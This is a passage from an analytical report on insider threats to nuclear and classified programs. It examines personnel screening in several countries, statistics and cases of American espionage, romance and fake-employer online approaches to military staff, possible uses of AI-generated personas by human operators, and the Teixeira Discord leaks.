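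Hoodbhoy also asked how anyone could know that there had been no failure when no independent body oversees the SPD. Luongo and Salik mentioned Pakistan's cooperation with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but both provide training and advice rather than audits of personnel files. Tahir Raza Naqvi, a retired brigadier at the SPD, confirmed in 2015 that the program had led to dismissals but would not say how many or why. He called those dismissed "incorrigible" and the checks "very solid." Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the program finds most extremists or only obvious cases such as the engineer with the pamphlets.

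The evidence best fits Clary's middle position. He thinks that others have exaggerated the danger, but that it is still unacceptably high and that the risk from insiders is greater than in any other established nuclear state. Pakistan has taken serious steps, but nobody can know whether they are enough. Clary was writing about peacetime, when the weapons are in storage. Pakistan has since developed short-range battlefield weapons, and Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told the Senate in 2016 that these "cannot be made as secure" once deployed. In a crisis, much more would depend on the loyalty of the junior officers in charge of them.

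### India, Britain, France and the NATO hosts

India faces some of the same militant groups as Pakistan, but one of its worst known insider cases concerned a guard's stability rather than his loyalty. In October 2014 he shot three colleagues dead at the civilian nuclear power complex at Kalpakkam, a case more like the killings at Bangor than the attack on Mehran. India has traditionally divided custody of its weapons between civilian scientists and the military, so no single organization can vouch for everyone involved.

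Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Its most thorough regular check, Developed Vetting, includes a review of the person's finances and a long interview about his or her private life. In 2015 William McNeilly, a junior submariner, published a long account of what he considered dangerous lapses in safety and security. He had come to believe that his conscience required him to break the rules, and his superiors learned of this only when the account became public. The Royal Navy rejected his claims and discharged him. In 2017 it dismissed nine crew members of the missile submarine *Vigilant* for using drugs.

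France relies more on a division of powers. A military counterintelligence service, the DRSD, investigates people who need clearances and watches for radicalization in the armed forces. A special branch of the gendarmerie, which is outside the bomber and submarine crews' chain of command, helps the government keep control of the weapons. A crew that came to share a dangerous belief would therefore still have to get past people from another service.

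The United States also has to trust some foreign personnel. Under the Department of the Air Force's manual, an assistant secretary of defense is responsible for ensuring that NATO allies whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons run a national program equivalent to the PRP. The rule covers access to the weapons but not to the American command system, since these allies are assumed to have no access to that system. Analysts believe the weapons are hosted in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. If these countries' programs closely resemble the American one, they will share its strengths on drugs and misconduct and its lack of detailed guidance on allegiance.

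In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied pilots train to deliver American bombs. If British personnel gain access to those bombs, the United States will have to make sure that their screening is equivalent to its own, which it does not have to do for the British warheads on Britain's submarines.

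## How foreign services recruited people whom vetting had approved

Screening that fully matched the American rules would show only that a British airman was fit for duty on the day he was certified. American espionage cases suggest that the greater danger comes later. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) concluded from 150 cases that very few people apply for a security clearance intending to spy. Most of those who spy decide to do so afterward, when their needs, opportunities and circumstances have changed.

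PERSEREC, a research center that the Pentagon set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker's spy ring, keeps a database of Americans publicly known to have spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the count to 209 people who began spying, or trying to, between 1947 and 2015.

Of these, 138 (two-thirds) held a clearance when they started. At least a dozen more had held one earlier and offered secrets they remembered or had kept. The share without a current clearance rose from 18% among those who began before 1980 to 43% among those who began after 1989, partly because the later group includes more people convicted of related crimes, such as illegal exports. The database leaves out anyone the government never caught or named.

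More than half of the people who began spying after 1989 were at least 40 years old. In the 2002 study, the median age was 34 for people who passed information and 24 for those caught at their first attempt. Herbig and Wiskoff argued that the government should shift some of its effort from applicants to people it had already cleared, because the most damaging spies had usually held positions of trust for some years.

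### Volunteers and recruits

Herbig could classify how 207 known spies began spying. Most of them, 120, volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives brought in the other 30.

Recruits did more harm on average than volunteers because they were much more likely to pass information. In the 2002 data, 51 of 54 recruits did so, compared with 58 of 94 volunteers. Many volunteers were young servicemen who acted on impulse and contacted an embassy that the FBI was watching. Professional recruiters take time to choose people with good access, and their recruits do not have to take this risk.

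Second Lieutenant Christopher Cooke, who approached the Soviets himself, was deputy commander of a Titan missile crew at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas, a PRP position. According to a case summary from DHRA, the Pentagon agency that oversees PERSEREC, he began phoning and visiting the Soviet embassy in late 1980 to offer classified information, and nobody ever fully established why. He gave away information so sensitive that the Air Force had to change Titan targets and codes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* (1981).

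A mistake seems to have exposed Cooke. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, reports that the FBI became suspicious after his car broke down and the embassy telephoned his parents' house. If so, neither the PRP nor the clearance system found him first. His crewmates could have noticed something, but he came from Virginia, and trips to the Washington area might have looked like visits home.

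The Justice Department declined to bring espionage charges against Cooke, and his lawyers said the Air Force had promised him immunity if he cooperated. The Christian Science Monitor's *Court-martial ordered for A-missile officer* (1981) reported that a military judge found nobody with the proper authority had made such a promise. Cooke appealed, and in 1982 the Court of Military Appeals ordered the charges dismissed in *Cooke v. Orser*, which freed him.

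The first check had the best chance of screening out John Walker. He had been convicted of burglary in his youth and joined the Navy instead of going to jail. The Navy later gave him access to its codes, and he sold them to the Soviet Union for 17 years, recruiting a friend, his brother and his son. Herbig and Wiskoff write that the burglaries accurately predicted his attitude to other people's property. That is easier to see in hindsight, since the armed services took in many delinquents on the same terms and most never spied.

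Walker's reinvestigations and PRP certification did not stop him either. His former wife, Barbara, knew more than any supervisor did, but the PRP did not require her to report him. She had known about the spying for years before she went to the FBI.

### Montes and Ames

Foreign services usually recruit people who already work for the agency they betray, but Cuba recruited Ana Montes before she joined hers. In 1984 she befriended Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student in Washington who was already a Cuban agent. Velazquez recruited her, and in March 1985 the two traveled secretly to Cuba for training. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency and became its top analyst on Cuba.

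Montes acted from belief, out of anger at American policy in Latin America, and took almost no money, so there was nothing for investigators to find in her finances. Those who vetted her before she was hired could in principle have discovered the trip or asked harder questions about her friend, but they did neither. In 1996 a colleague told the agency's security staff that he suspected her. An investigator interviewed her but closed the matter for lack of evidence. Four years later, the same investigator learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and saw that Montes fit the description.

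The FBI arrested her on September 21, 2001, earlier than planned because officials feared she would pass on plans for the American response to the September 11 attacks. The colleague's suspicion was correct, but it became useful only when someone combined it with intelligence from another source.

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, at first to pay off debts. He passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. He paid cash for an expensive house, and a colleague reported his new wealth in 1989.

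The checks on Ames produced two reassuring results and one accurate warning, which the CIA did not pursue urgently for years. Investigators exposed him while trying to find out why the agency had lost so many of its Soviet sources. They compared his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official and found that they matched. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

Polygraphs can be useful despite Ames's case, although they miss some spies and flag some innocent people. Another CIA officer, Harold James Nicholson, began selling secrets to Russia a few months after Ames's arrest. He did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995, which led investigators to examine his travel and finances and put him under surveillance. They arrested him 13 months later.

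### Motives and their limits

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, remarked that scholars had written little about traitors as a class. The best-known model of their motives, which comes from intelligence training, lists money, ideology, coercion and ego. PERSEREC uses finer categories, including "divided loyalties", any commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States, and "ingratiation", the wish to please or help somebody. The table shows the strongest motive of each of the 209 people, by the period in which they began.

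| Strongest motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Money has become a less dominant motive, but its decline is smaller than in the older Defense Department figures that Schouten quoted, which fell from 74% to 7%. Those percentages probably cover only people with a single motive. Counted the same way, Herbig's later data give 76% for the 1980s and 32% for 1990 to 2015.

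Coercion was the strongest motive for only five known American spies, all of whom began spying before 1980. The PRP manual's clause on blackmail and embarrassing secrets therefore addresses a rare motive.

Ingratiation is the motive closest to grooming, though the four-part model does not list it separately. It was seldom the strongest motive, but it was among the motives of 22 of the 67 people who began after 1989, or about a third, compared with 6 of the 68 who began before 1980.

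These categories depend on the judgment of researchers working from press reports and court records, and caught spies tend to describe their own motives generously. The categories also overlap. Ames later said he had wanted the money as proof that he "was not a failure," so a researcher could reasonably classify his motive as money or ego. Herbig cites a psychiatrist who interviewed three men who had spied for money and concluded that an intolerable sense of failure was the underlying motive.

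A more serious weakness is that the same motives and troubles are common among people who never spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the 150 spies they studied had at least one kind of behavior or circumstance that counts against a person under the clearance guidelines. They could not say whether this share was higher than in the rest of the cleared workforce, and they warned that such traits cannot by themselves predict espionage.

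Even if debt is linked to spying, almost all cleared people with serious debts would be loyal, because the base rate, the share of spies in the whole population, is so low. In 1985, the peak year, 35 Americans are now known to have been spying or trying to, while 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. About 39% of the spies in the database had debts that made them willing to sell secrets, which would be 14 of the 35. Suppose that only 5% of cleared people had debts as serious. An investigator who picked one of those 215,000 people at random would have roughly one chance in 15,000 of finding a spy.

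### Crises and changes in behavior

In the 2002 study, 41 of the 150 spies had gone through a death in the family, a divorce, an affair or some similar upheaval in the months before they began spying. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer with access to stealth aircraft secrets, had a failed marriage and mounting debts in 1984. His clearance was due for review, and he feared that investigators would find the debts and he would lose his job. Partly because of that fear, he tried to raise money by selling documents to the Soviets, and the FBI caught him.

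Herbig and Wiskoff were cautious about this pattern because most people face some upheaval in any eight-month period. Their list of upheavals also included engagements and moves to a new home.

Screening that relies on supervisors and crewmates depends on changes they can see. In Herbig's data on 209 cases, other people reported radically different behavior before the espionage began in only 16, and noticeable changes that appeared only during the spying in another 13. The real numbers must be higher because the sources are incomplete. But the signs that observers did report mostly involved money. Debt was a problem for 68 people, and 44 showed unexplained wealth while they were spying. Colleagues would have seen fewer signs in a person who changed through friendship or conviction.

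### Friends and lovers

Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference in Hawaii in 2011. He worked as a contractor at the headquarters of US Pacific Command and held one of the highest clearances. They became friends and then lovers. She asked for help with her research, and in answering her questions he gave her secrets about nuclear war plans, early-warning radars and missile defenses.

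Bishop's lawyer told the court that his client had acted for love and meant no harm to the United States. The public record does not establish whether a foreign service had sent the woman, because prosecutors never charged or named her, though the press called the affair a trap. Bishop received 87 months in prison. The rule that he report foreign contacts was the check most likely to catch him, but he evaded it by concealing who she was. A decade later David Slater, a civilian at US Strategic Command, shared secrets with someone he knew only online who claimed to be a woman.

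Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, knew he was breaking the rules when he gave documents to Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman. Kuo treated him to meals and trips and suggested that he could become a partner in a consulting firm. Bergersen believed the documents were going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending them to China.

The FBI discovered Bergersen while investigating another Chinese operation in California, not through a routine check. Agents searched a suspect's home, found Kuo's name in an address book, then followed Kuo and watched him meet Bergersen. An interview question about loyalty to China might not have exposed Bergersen, because he could have truthfully denied having any.

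### What caught them

Herbig counted 258 detections by a known method, with some people detected in more than one way. Surveillance accounted for 83 and tips for 71. The rest included confessions, offers to sell information, telephone taps and a mixed group that included suspicious polygraph results. Much is missing from these figures because authorities usually conceal how they found a spy. The count also does not show how often a routine check prompted the surveillance.

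Reinvestigations did poorly at finding spies. At least six people in the 2002 study received or kept clearances while spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer who sold secrets to the Soviets and East Germans, passed two reviews despite living lavishly and giving conflicting explanations for his money. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that these reviews were designed to judge general trustworthiness, which involves different questions from looking for spies.

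A review can limit espionage even when it doesn't detect it. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, had been selling secrets to the Soviets for two years when he lost his access to classified files in 1990, after a reinvestigation found that he was in debt. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998.

Colleagues sometimes detected spies whom vetting had approved. In 1986 co-workers of Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, noticed that he copied too many documents, spent freely and boasted about foreign agents. They reported him, and investigators filmed him copying classified papers. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin in the 1980s, kept his access despite warning signs. Lonely and afraid to be open about his homosexuality, he told his supervisors that he did not want his job and that they should take his clearance. They sent him to counseling but left him in place because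 he would have been hard to replace. East German agents then gave him the acceptance he wanted, and he supplied them with secrets for years. By his own account, people twice walked in on him while he was photographing documents, apologized and left.

Allen's colleagues may have come forward because they had noticed several odd facts that all concerned documents, money or foreign agents. In later PERSEREC focus groups, cleared employees said they would overcome their reluctance to report a colleague if the behavior was serious and clearly linked to security. They were less willing to report drinking or marital trouble. People may not do what they tell a focus group they would do, but these answers suggest that colleagues would hesitate to report a friend whose opinions had shifted but who had broken no rule.

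### Wei, Schultz and Tian

A CIA essay on the psychology of espionage and leaking argues that the internet, mobile phones and social media have changed both spying and how people relate to one another. Two recent military cases fit this description, though neither man worked with nuclear weapons.

Jinchao Wei was a sailor on the amphibious assault ship *Essex* in San Diego. A Chinese intelligence officer contacted him through social media in early 2022, and over the next 18 months Wei sold him technical manuals and details about Navy ships for more than $12,000. Early on, Wei told another sailor that the approach looked like espionage. That sailor was better placed to stop him than any database check, but private advice to break off contact was not enough. A jury convicted Wei in August 2025, and in January 2026 a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison.

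Korbein Schultz was an Army intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance. Beginning in 2022, he sold at least 92 sensitive documents for about $42,000 to someone who had first approached him online with an offer of paid research. He pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received seven years in prison in April 2025. The work began as something close to an ordinary second job. If he had reported it, the clearance guideline on outside activities might have applied well before the requests became plainly criminal.

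The sums were small compared with what Ames received. Automated financial checks are less likely to flag payments of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars at a time than a house bought with cash.

In March 2025 a federal grand jury charged Li Tian, an Army officer at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, with conspiring to commit bribery and steal government property. Prosecutors alleged that he had gathered sensitive information about Army weapons and passed it to Ruoyu Duan, a former soldier, for money. If the allegation is true, Tian was paid by someone with a military background like his own, whom an officer might not think to mention when asked to list suspicious foreign contacts.

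## Fake online identities aimed at military personnel

The sailor Jinchao Wei suspected early that he was dealing with a spy, but other targets never do. Someone with a false name, photograph and life story contacts the target, posing as a possible girlfriend, employer or client. The target may believe in that person for months, and may even give away secrets without thinking of himself as a spy.

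A traditional recruiter usually has to reveal eventually that he speaks for a government or a cause, because he wants his agent to follow instructions. Ana Montes, for example, could have had little doubt about whom she was serving once she had traveled secretly to Cuba for training. An operator with a false identity can avoid revealing whom he works for. He also takes less risk, since he can write from another country and loses very little if a target ignores him, so he can practically approach many people at once.

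An officer who sends classified information to a woman he met online knows he is breaking the law, even if he is wrong about whom he is helping. But an engineer who opens an infected file from a supposed recruiter may not realize that he has given anything away.

### David Slater at Strategic Command

The case closest to the American nuclear forces is David Slater's. He worked at US Strategic Command in Nebraska after 39 years on active and reserve duty in the Army. *Retired Army officer may have leaked secrets to honeypot spy* (Schogol, 2024) lists deployments to Iraq and Qatar and three to Afghanistan. He retired as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020 and started work as an Air Force civilian in the command's logistics directorate in August 2021.

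Slater held a Top Secret clearance and also had access to a restricted category of intelligence. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America vs. David Franklin Slater* (2024), he signed a nondisclosure agreement on August 23, 2021, and completed seven training courses later that week. Two covered counterintelligence awareness and reporting, and another covered information that foreigners may not see.

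Six months later, Russia invaded Ukraine, and Slater began attending classified briefings on the war. From February to April 2022 he also corresponded, by email and through a foreign dating site, with someone who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. The indictment quotes nine of her messages. In the first, on March 7, she asked whether he trusted an American intelligence report about Russian troops. Four days later she asked what was on the screens in "the special room." By the middle of the month she was calling him "my secret informant love!" On April 21 she mentioned that he was working in the operations center that day.

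Prosecutors charged Slater with two disclosures, one about military targets on March 28 and one about Russian military capabilities on April 13. Both contained information classified as Secret, one level below the material in some of his briefings. Brading, who writes for the Air Force's investigators, reports in *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak* that Slater also passed on the travel plans of American officials. On April 14 his correspondent thanked him for telling her that two officials were going to Kyiv. Courthouse News' *Retired Army officer pleads guilty to sharing secrets on foreign dating website* (2025) reports that two members of Congress arrived there the same day.

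Federal agents arrested Slater on March 2, 2024, almost two years after the last message in the indictment. In July 2025 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to disclose national defense information, and prosecutors dropped two other counts. On October 8 a federal judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and a year of supervised release, and fined him $25,000. The prison term was at the bottom of the range the two sides had agreed on.

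It is still unclear what Slater thought he was doing. The indictment quotes his correspondent's messages but none of his own, and nobody explained his motive at the plea hearing. He may have taken "secret agent" as a lovers' joke, or told himself that he was helping a country his own government supported. But he admitted in a handwritten statement to the court that he knew he was not allowed to share the information.

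Court papers do not identify the correspondent or indicate whether she was working for Ukraine or Russia, according to the Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025), and the US attorney's office declined to say. Press reports called her a "honeypot spy," which is plausible given her questions, but the public evidence does not rule out a private person, or even a real Ukrainian woman desperate for news.

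No public evidence shows that Slater was in the PRP. The indictment does not mention the program, and a logistics job with access to briefings on a foreign war would not obviously require nuclear certification. His case is therefore evidence about the security clearance and the training that goes with it, neither of which prevented the leak. The rules clearly covered what he did, and ignorance of them is a poor explanation because he had taken two courses on this danger six months before the charged contact began. The Justice Department's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* quotes the US attorney for Nebraska as saying that Slater's years of military experience should have made him suspicious.

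### Robin Sage and the NATO exercise

Criminal cases cannot show how often such approaches work, because failed attempts rarely reach court. Two experiments give some idea, though neither measured a success rate.

Around 2010 the security researcher Thomas Ryan created profiles on three social networks for Robin Sage, a fictional Navy cyberthreat analyst. IT World Canada's *Fake femme fatale shows social network risks* reports that she connected with some 300 men and women in the military, intelligence agencies and the security business. Many of them worked in fields where people are supposed to be suspicious. But accepting a stranger's connection request is a very small step, and most of the 300 would presumably have refused a request for classified documents.

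*The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes the second experiment, in which researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia played the enemy during a military exercise in an allied country. After three to four weeks of preparation, they used public information, fake pages and fake profiles to learn about the soldiers and try to influence them.

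The researchers identified every member of certain units, located several battalions, and learned about troop movements. Every soldier they directly deceived gave them phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment. They also got some soldiers to disobey orders. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that at least two left their posts to meet a woman who did not exist. *NATO Troops Were Located, Tricked Into Disobeying Orders in Research Experiment* (2019), which relies on an article in *Wired*, says that the team identified 150 soldiers and spent only $60.

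Bay and Biteniece withheld their exact methods and success rates for security reasons. Readers can't tell whether the two soldiers who left their posts were typical or exceptionally gullible without knowing how many soldiers the researchers tried to influence. Leaving a post is also less serious during an exercise than in wartime, although the soldiers believed the woman was real and knew they were supposed to stay.

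The experiment also showed that some defenses worked. Facebook suspended several fake pages and profiles, some within hours. The armed forces being tested reported others, and someone once circulated a warning about a fake page. But some fakes lasted until the end of the exercise, and the researchers needed only a few to succeed.

### Hamas and Israeli soldiers

In February 2020 the Israeli military said it had broken up an operation in which members of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, posed online as young women. It was the third such operation since 2017. The supposed women befriended soldiers and persuaded some of them to install what looked like a photo-sharing app, which gave Hamas access to their phones.

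Accounts of the damage differ. Jewish News' *IDF foils Hamas honey trap operation aimed at hundreds of solders’ phones* reports that Hamas approached hundreds of soldiers and that dozens installed the spyware. The Jerusalem Post's *Sometimes the third time is not the charm* says that Hamas hacked the phones of hundreds of soldiers and officers, though that figure may cover all three operations. The military said no classified information had leaked, but it had an interest in playing down the harm.

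If the first account is right, most of the soldiers Hamas approached did not install the app. Those who did had no need to betray anyone, because the software collected the information itself. They fit the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of an unwitting insider much better than Slater does.

A researcher at the security company Check Point told *Forbes* that some victims had been in touch with a Hamas operator for a year without knowing it, Morocco World News (2020) reports. According to The Independent, the operators often wrote poor Hebrew, which the supposed women explained by claiming to be immigrants. This explained away errors that should have made soldiers suspicious.

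### Indian defense staff

Indian investigators have reported many similar approaches, which they attribute to Pakistani intelligence. Several of the cases are still in court, and one shows why early accusations deserve caution.

Pradeep Kurulkar headed an engineering laboratory of India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which develops weapons. Police arrested him in May 2023 and accused him of sharing sensitive information with a supposed woman called Zara Dasgupta. The Week's *DRDO scientist honeytrap* (2023) reports that, according to the charge sheet, the two discussed missile systems, drones and duty charts. He also allegedly gave her the contact details of two other senior scientists. If so, the operator could have used his trust to reach these colleagues, who might have been less wary of someone he knew.

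Kurulkar says the information was already public. In April 2026 the Bombay High Court refused him bail, noting that he had continued the intimate conversations for more than a year, according to The Hitavada's *HC denies bail to ex-DRDO scientist in spying case* (2026). A special court framed charges against him that June, allowing the case to go to trial, as Ansari (2026) reports in *Pune Court Clears Way for Trial of Ex-DRDO Scientist Kurulkar*.

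Nishant Agarwal was an engineer at BrahMos Aerospace, which makes cruise missiles. He had won a DRDO award for young scientists, and his superior rated his work "very good" and "outstanding." On LinkedIn he discussed a job abroad with Sejal Kapoor, a supposed recruiter whose account investigators traced to Pakistan. He also downloaded software she recommended, which was malware. Police arrested him in October 2018, and a trial court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2024.

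In December 2025 the Bombay High Court overturned almost all of the convictions. The judges found no proof that Agarwal had intended to help a foreign power, according to ThePrint's *7 yrs ago, a BrahMos scientist was arrested for 'spying for Pakistan'*. SCC Online, an Indian legal news service, reports that he had never sent Kapoor any missile documents and that prosecutors had not shown that any data leaked. The court upheld only a conviction for failing to take reasonable care of official information, for which he had already served his three-year sentence. *BrahMos Espionage Case* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that the state of Uttar Pradesh appealed and that the Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to hear from both sides.

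If the High Court is right, Agarwal was a careless job-seeker whom the authorities treated as a spy for seven years. A program that punishes deceived people as harshly as traitors gives them a strong reason to keep quiet once they realize what has happened.

According to ANI's *Bombay HC's Nagpur Bench sets aside life term of former BrahMos scientist*, investigators say the false profile that targeted Agarwal approached more than 98 people in the army, air force and other defense establishments between 2015 and 2018. Many of those people may have ignored it.

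The approaches have apparently continued. In May 2026 police in Delhi arrested a serving air force wing commander (equivalent to a lieutenant colonel) on suspicion of sharing classified documents with a Pakistani operative, according to Hindustan Times' *From Navy sailors to a DRDO scientist* (2026). Outlook India's *IAF Officer Allegedly Shared War Plans for Explicit Photos* (2026) reports that the charge sheet alleges he gave away war plans in return for explicit photographs. In early December the government had not yet given prosecutors the permission they need to try him, according to Webindia123's *IAF espionage case* (2026).

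In October 2026 investigators also questioned 13 navy personnel about information from the Eastern Naval Command at Visakhapatnam and had by then arrested two people in the case, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Op Dolphin’s Nose’ in 2019 and now ‘Op Firewall’* (2026). Neither investigation has led to a conviction, so both are better evidence of what Indian authorities suspect than of what Pakistan achieved.

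### Fake employers and AI-generated faces

American officials now worry about fake employers at least as much as fake romantic partners. On June 10, 2026, federal authorities seized 13 websites that posed as consulting firms and advertised work for people with security clearances. The Justice Department, which suspects the operators are Chinese agents, said they began creating the sites in November 2023. The operators paid for research reports and pressed applicants for "insider" information. They have denied that any foreign government was involved.

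The week before the seizure, the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had issued a bulletin warning of Chinese spies on job websites. In November 2025, the US Army's intelligence chief had sent a similar warning to more than a million people. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* describes a wider network of more than 100 suspicious sites, which the analyst Max Lesser uncovered. He said it was unclear how often the sites had persuaded anyone to share sensitive material.

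Nextgov/FCW counted at least five cases in 2025 in which the Justice Department accused current or former government personnel of passing information to foreign intelligence services, compared with one or two in most other recent years. In nearly all of them, the first contact was online. The increase may reflect more spying or more prosecutions, and much of the conduct began before 2025. Some of the accused believed they were working for real consulting firms.

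The FBI's warnings about AI go further than the evidence it has made public. In the Justice Department's announcement, Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that Chinese services were using AI-generated content to "trick, recruit, or coerce" people with clearances. He had also released a video about AI-generated personas. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the video, communications from such personas often appear "linguistically flawless."

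In the seizure case, investigators describe a more modest use of AI. The operators put AI-generated photographs on the sites to make their invented staff look real. They also used stolen identities, fictitious names, encrypted messaging and unusually generous payments, none of which requires AI. The announcement does not show that AI conducted any of the conversations or that the photographs were decisive in fooling anyone. Some of the sites that Lesser found had awkward English, which a chatbot could easily have fixed.

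In the earlier cases, people ran these deceptions without modern chatbots. Hamas's three operations, Agarwal's conversations and Slater's correspondence all took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Slater gave his correspondent secrets even though she wrote in broken English.

AI may well make such operations cheaper and harder to recognize. A chatbot can write fluent Hebrew or English, remember what a target said months earlier, and reply at any hour, so one operator could maintain many more conversations. But no public case in this group establishes that an AI gained a service member's trust by itself. Experiments on AI persuasion are better evidence about whether it could.

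### Who responded, and what exposed the operations

The known targets were experienced or accomplished people rather than naive young recruits. Slater was about 61 and had decades of experience. Kurulkar ran a laboratory, and Agarwal was an award-winning engineer with excellent reports. Robin Sage's contacts included security professionals. A commander looking for carelessness, drinking or poor work would have had little reason to suspect Agarwal, and the public accounts mention no such problems with Slater or Kurulkar.

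These people all had access to something valuable and a correspondent who offered something they might want, such as affection, admiration or a better job. Like debt or low morale, those wishes are too common to identify likely victims. The cases also provide little information about people who received similar messages and deleted them, so it is unclear whether the victims were unusually trusting or received a message that appealed to them when they were vulnerable.

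After Slater's arrest, a Pentagon spokesman said the recent incidents did not point to an espionage problem within the ranks, but he could speak only about cases the authorities had found.

When it is publicly known how an operation was discovered, the clues usually came from the operators' own activity or from people they had approached. Hamas used servers that Israel already knew about and at least one profile from an earlier operation, according to Ynet's *IDF thwarts Hamas online honey pot plot*. Indian police started with fake Facebook accounts traced to Islamabad and then found their link to Agarwal. The case against Kurulkar began with a complaint from DRDO, so an internal check may have worked. The authorities have not explained what led them to Slater.

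The 13 consulting sites came to light because some of their targets reported them. Tucker (2026), in *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China*, quotes an FBI official who said that people had come forward because "something didn't seem right," including payments in cryptocurrency. This is encouraging evidence for programs that rely on people to report their own contacts. However, these targets could report without confessing to a crime, which Slater could no longer do after March 28.

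The duty to report foreign contacts also works less well when the target does not know that a contact is foreign. Slater's correspondent said she lived in Ukraine, so he had reason to think security officials would want to know about the relationship. But Hamas's operators posed as Israelis, and some of the suspicious consulting firms implied that they were in Boston.

Fluent AI would remove poor language as a clue, but it would not hide a suspicious payment or a known server. Those clues arose in these cases because the operators wanted documents, answers or access to a phone. Someone who wanted only to change an officer's beliefs about an enemy or her own government would not need to send her money or malicious software, and might never ask her for a secret.

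## Radicalization in online communities and the Teixeira leaks

An online group can lead someone to give away secrets even when nobody in it works for a foreign government. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, to a group on the chat platform Discord. There is no public evidence that a foreign intelligence service recruited him.

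Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base. He held a Top Secret clearance but had no known nuclear duties, so his case is evidence about the clearance system and colleagues' willingness to report, but only indirectly about the PRP.

### What investigators and supervisors knew

In 2018, when Teixeira was 16, his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talking about guns, Molotov cocktails and racial threats, according to prosecutors' later court filings. The local police cited the remarks when they refused him a firearms permit. He enlisted in September 2019 and received his clearance in June 2021.

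The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) confirms that the background check found "some negative information," which presumably included the suspension. The adjudicators weighed his whole record and approved him. That was a defensible decision about a 19-year-old, since many teenagers say ugly things and grow out of them. But he could have been monitored more closely. Nobody told his unit what the investigators had learned, because units do not routinely receive those details.

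The FBI believes Teixeira began posting secrets by February 2022, first as retyped text and then, from about January 2023, as photographs of documents. His colleagues noticed him behaving oddly four times.

| Date | What colleagues saw | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| September 15, 2022 | He was copying intelligence onto a sticky note | Told him to shred it and stop, and wrote a memo |
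| October 25, 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others | Ordered him to stop, and wrote a memo |
| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a memo, and gave security officials a much milder account |

Nobody checked what was on the note or whether Teixeira shredded it. The inspector general concluded that three people in his supervisory chain knew they had to report him and intentionally did not, because they feared security officials might "overreact." A full report would probably have shortened the leaks by several months, but it could not have prevented them, because they began about five months before the first incident. CBS News noted that his supervisors did not know he was posting secrets.

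The unit's habits made Teixeira's behavior look less strange. Leaders encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to learn why their work mattered, which made it harder to tell snooping from healthy curiosity. On night shifts, members of a three-person crew could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed. The two-person rule would have made unobserved printing harder, but it protects weapons, not documents. Formal discipline for airmen on federal duty also required coordination with another unit near Washington, so some supervisors preferred informal memos, which security officials never saw.

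The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The wing commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his command, and Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led the intelligence group, received administrative action, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act. In November 2024, Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. A court-martial added a dishonorable discharge in March 2025.

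### Status or ideology

There is plenty of evidence that Teixeira held or at least voiced extreme views. He posted racist and sexist memes along with the documents, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). Prosecutors quoted messages in which he said he would like to kill large numbers of people and discussed shooting from a vehicle. He kept guns at home, so prosecutors had reason to take the messages seriously. A member of the group told *The Washington Post* that he complained about government overreach.

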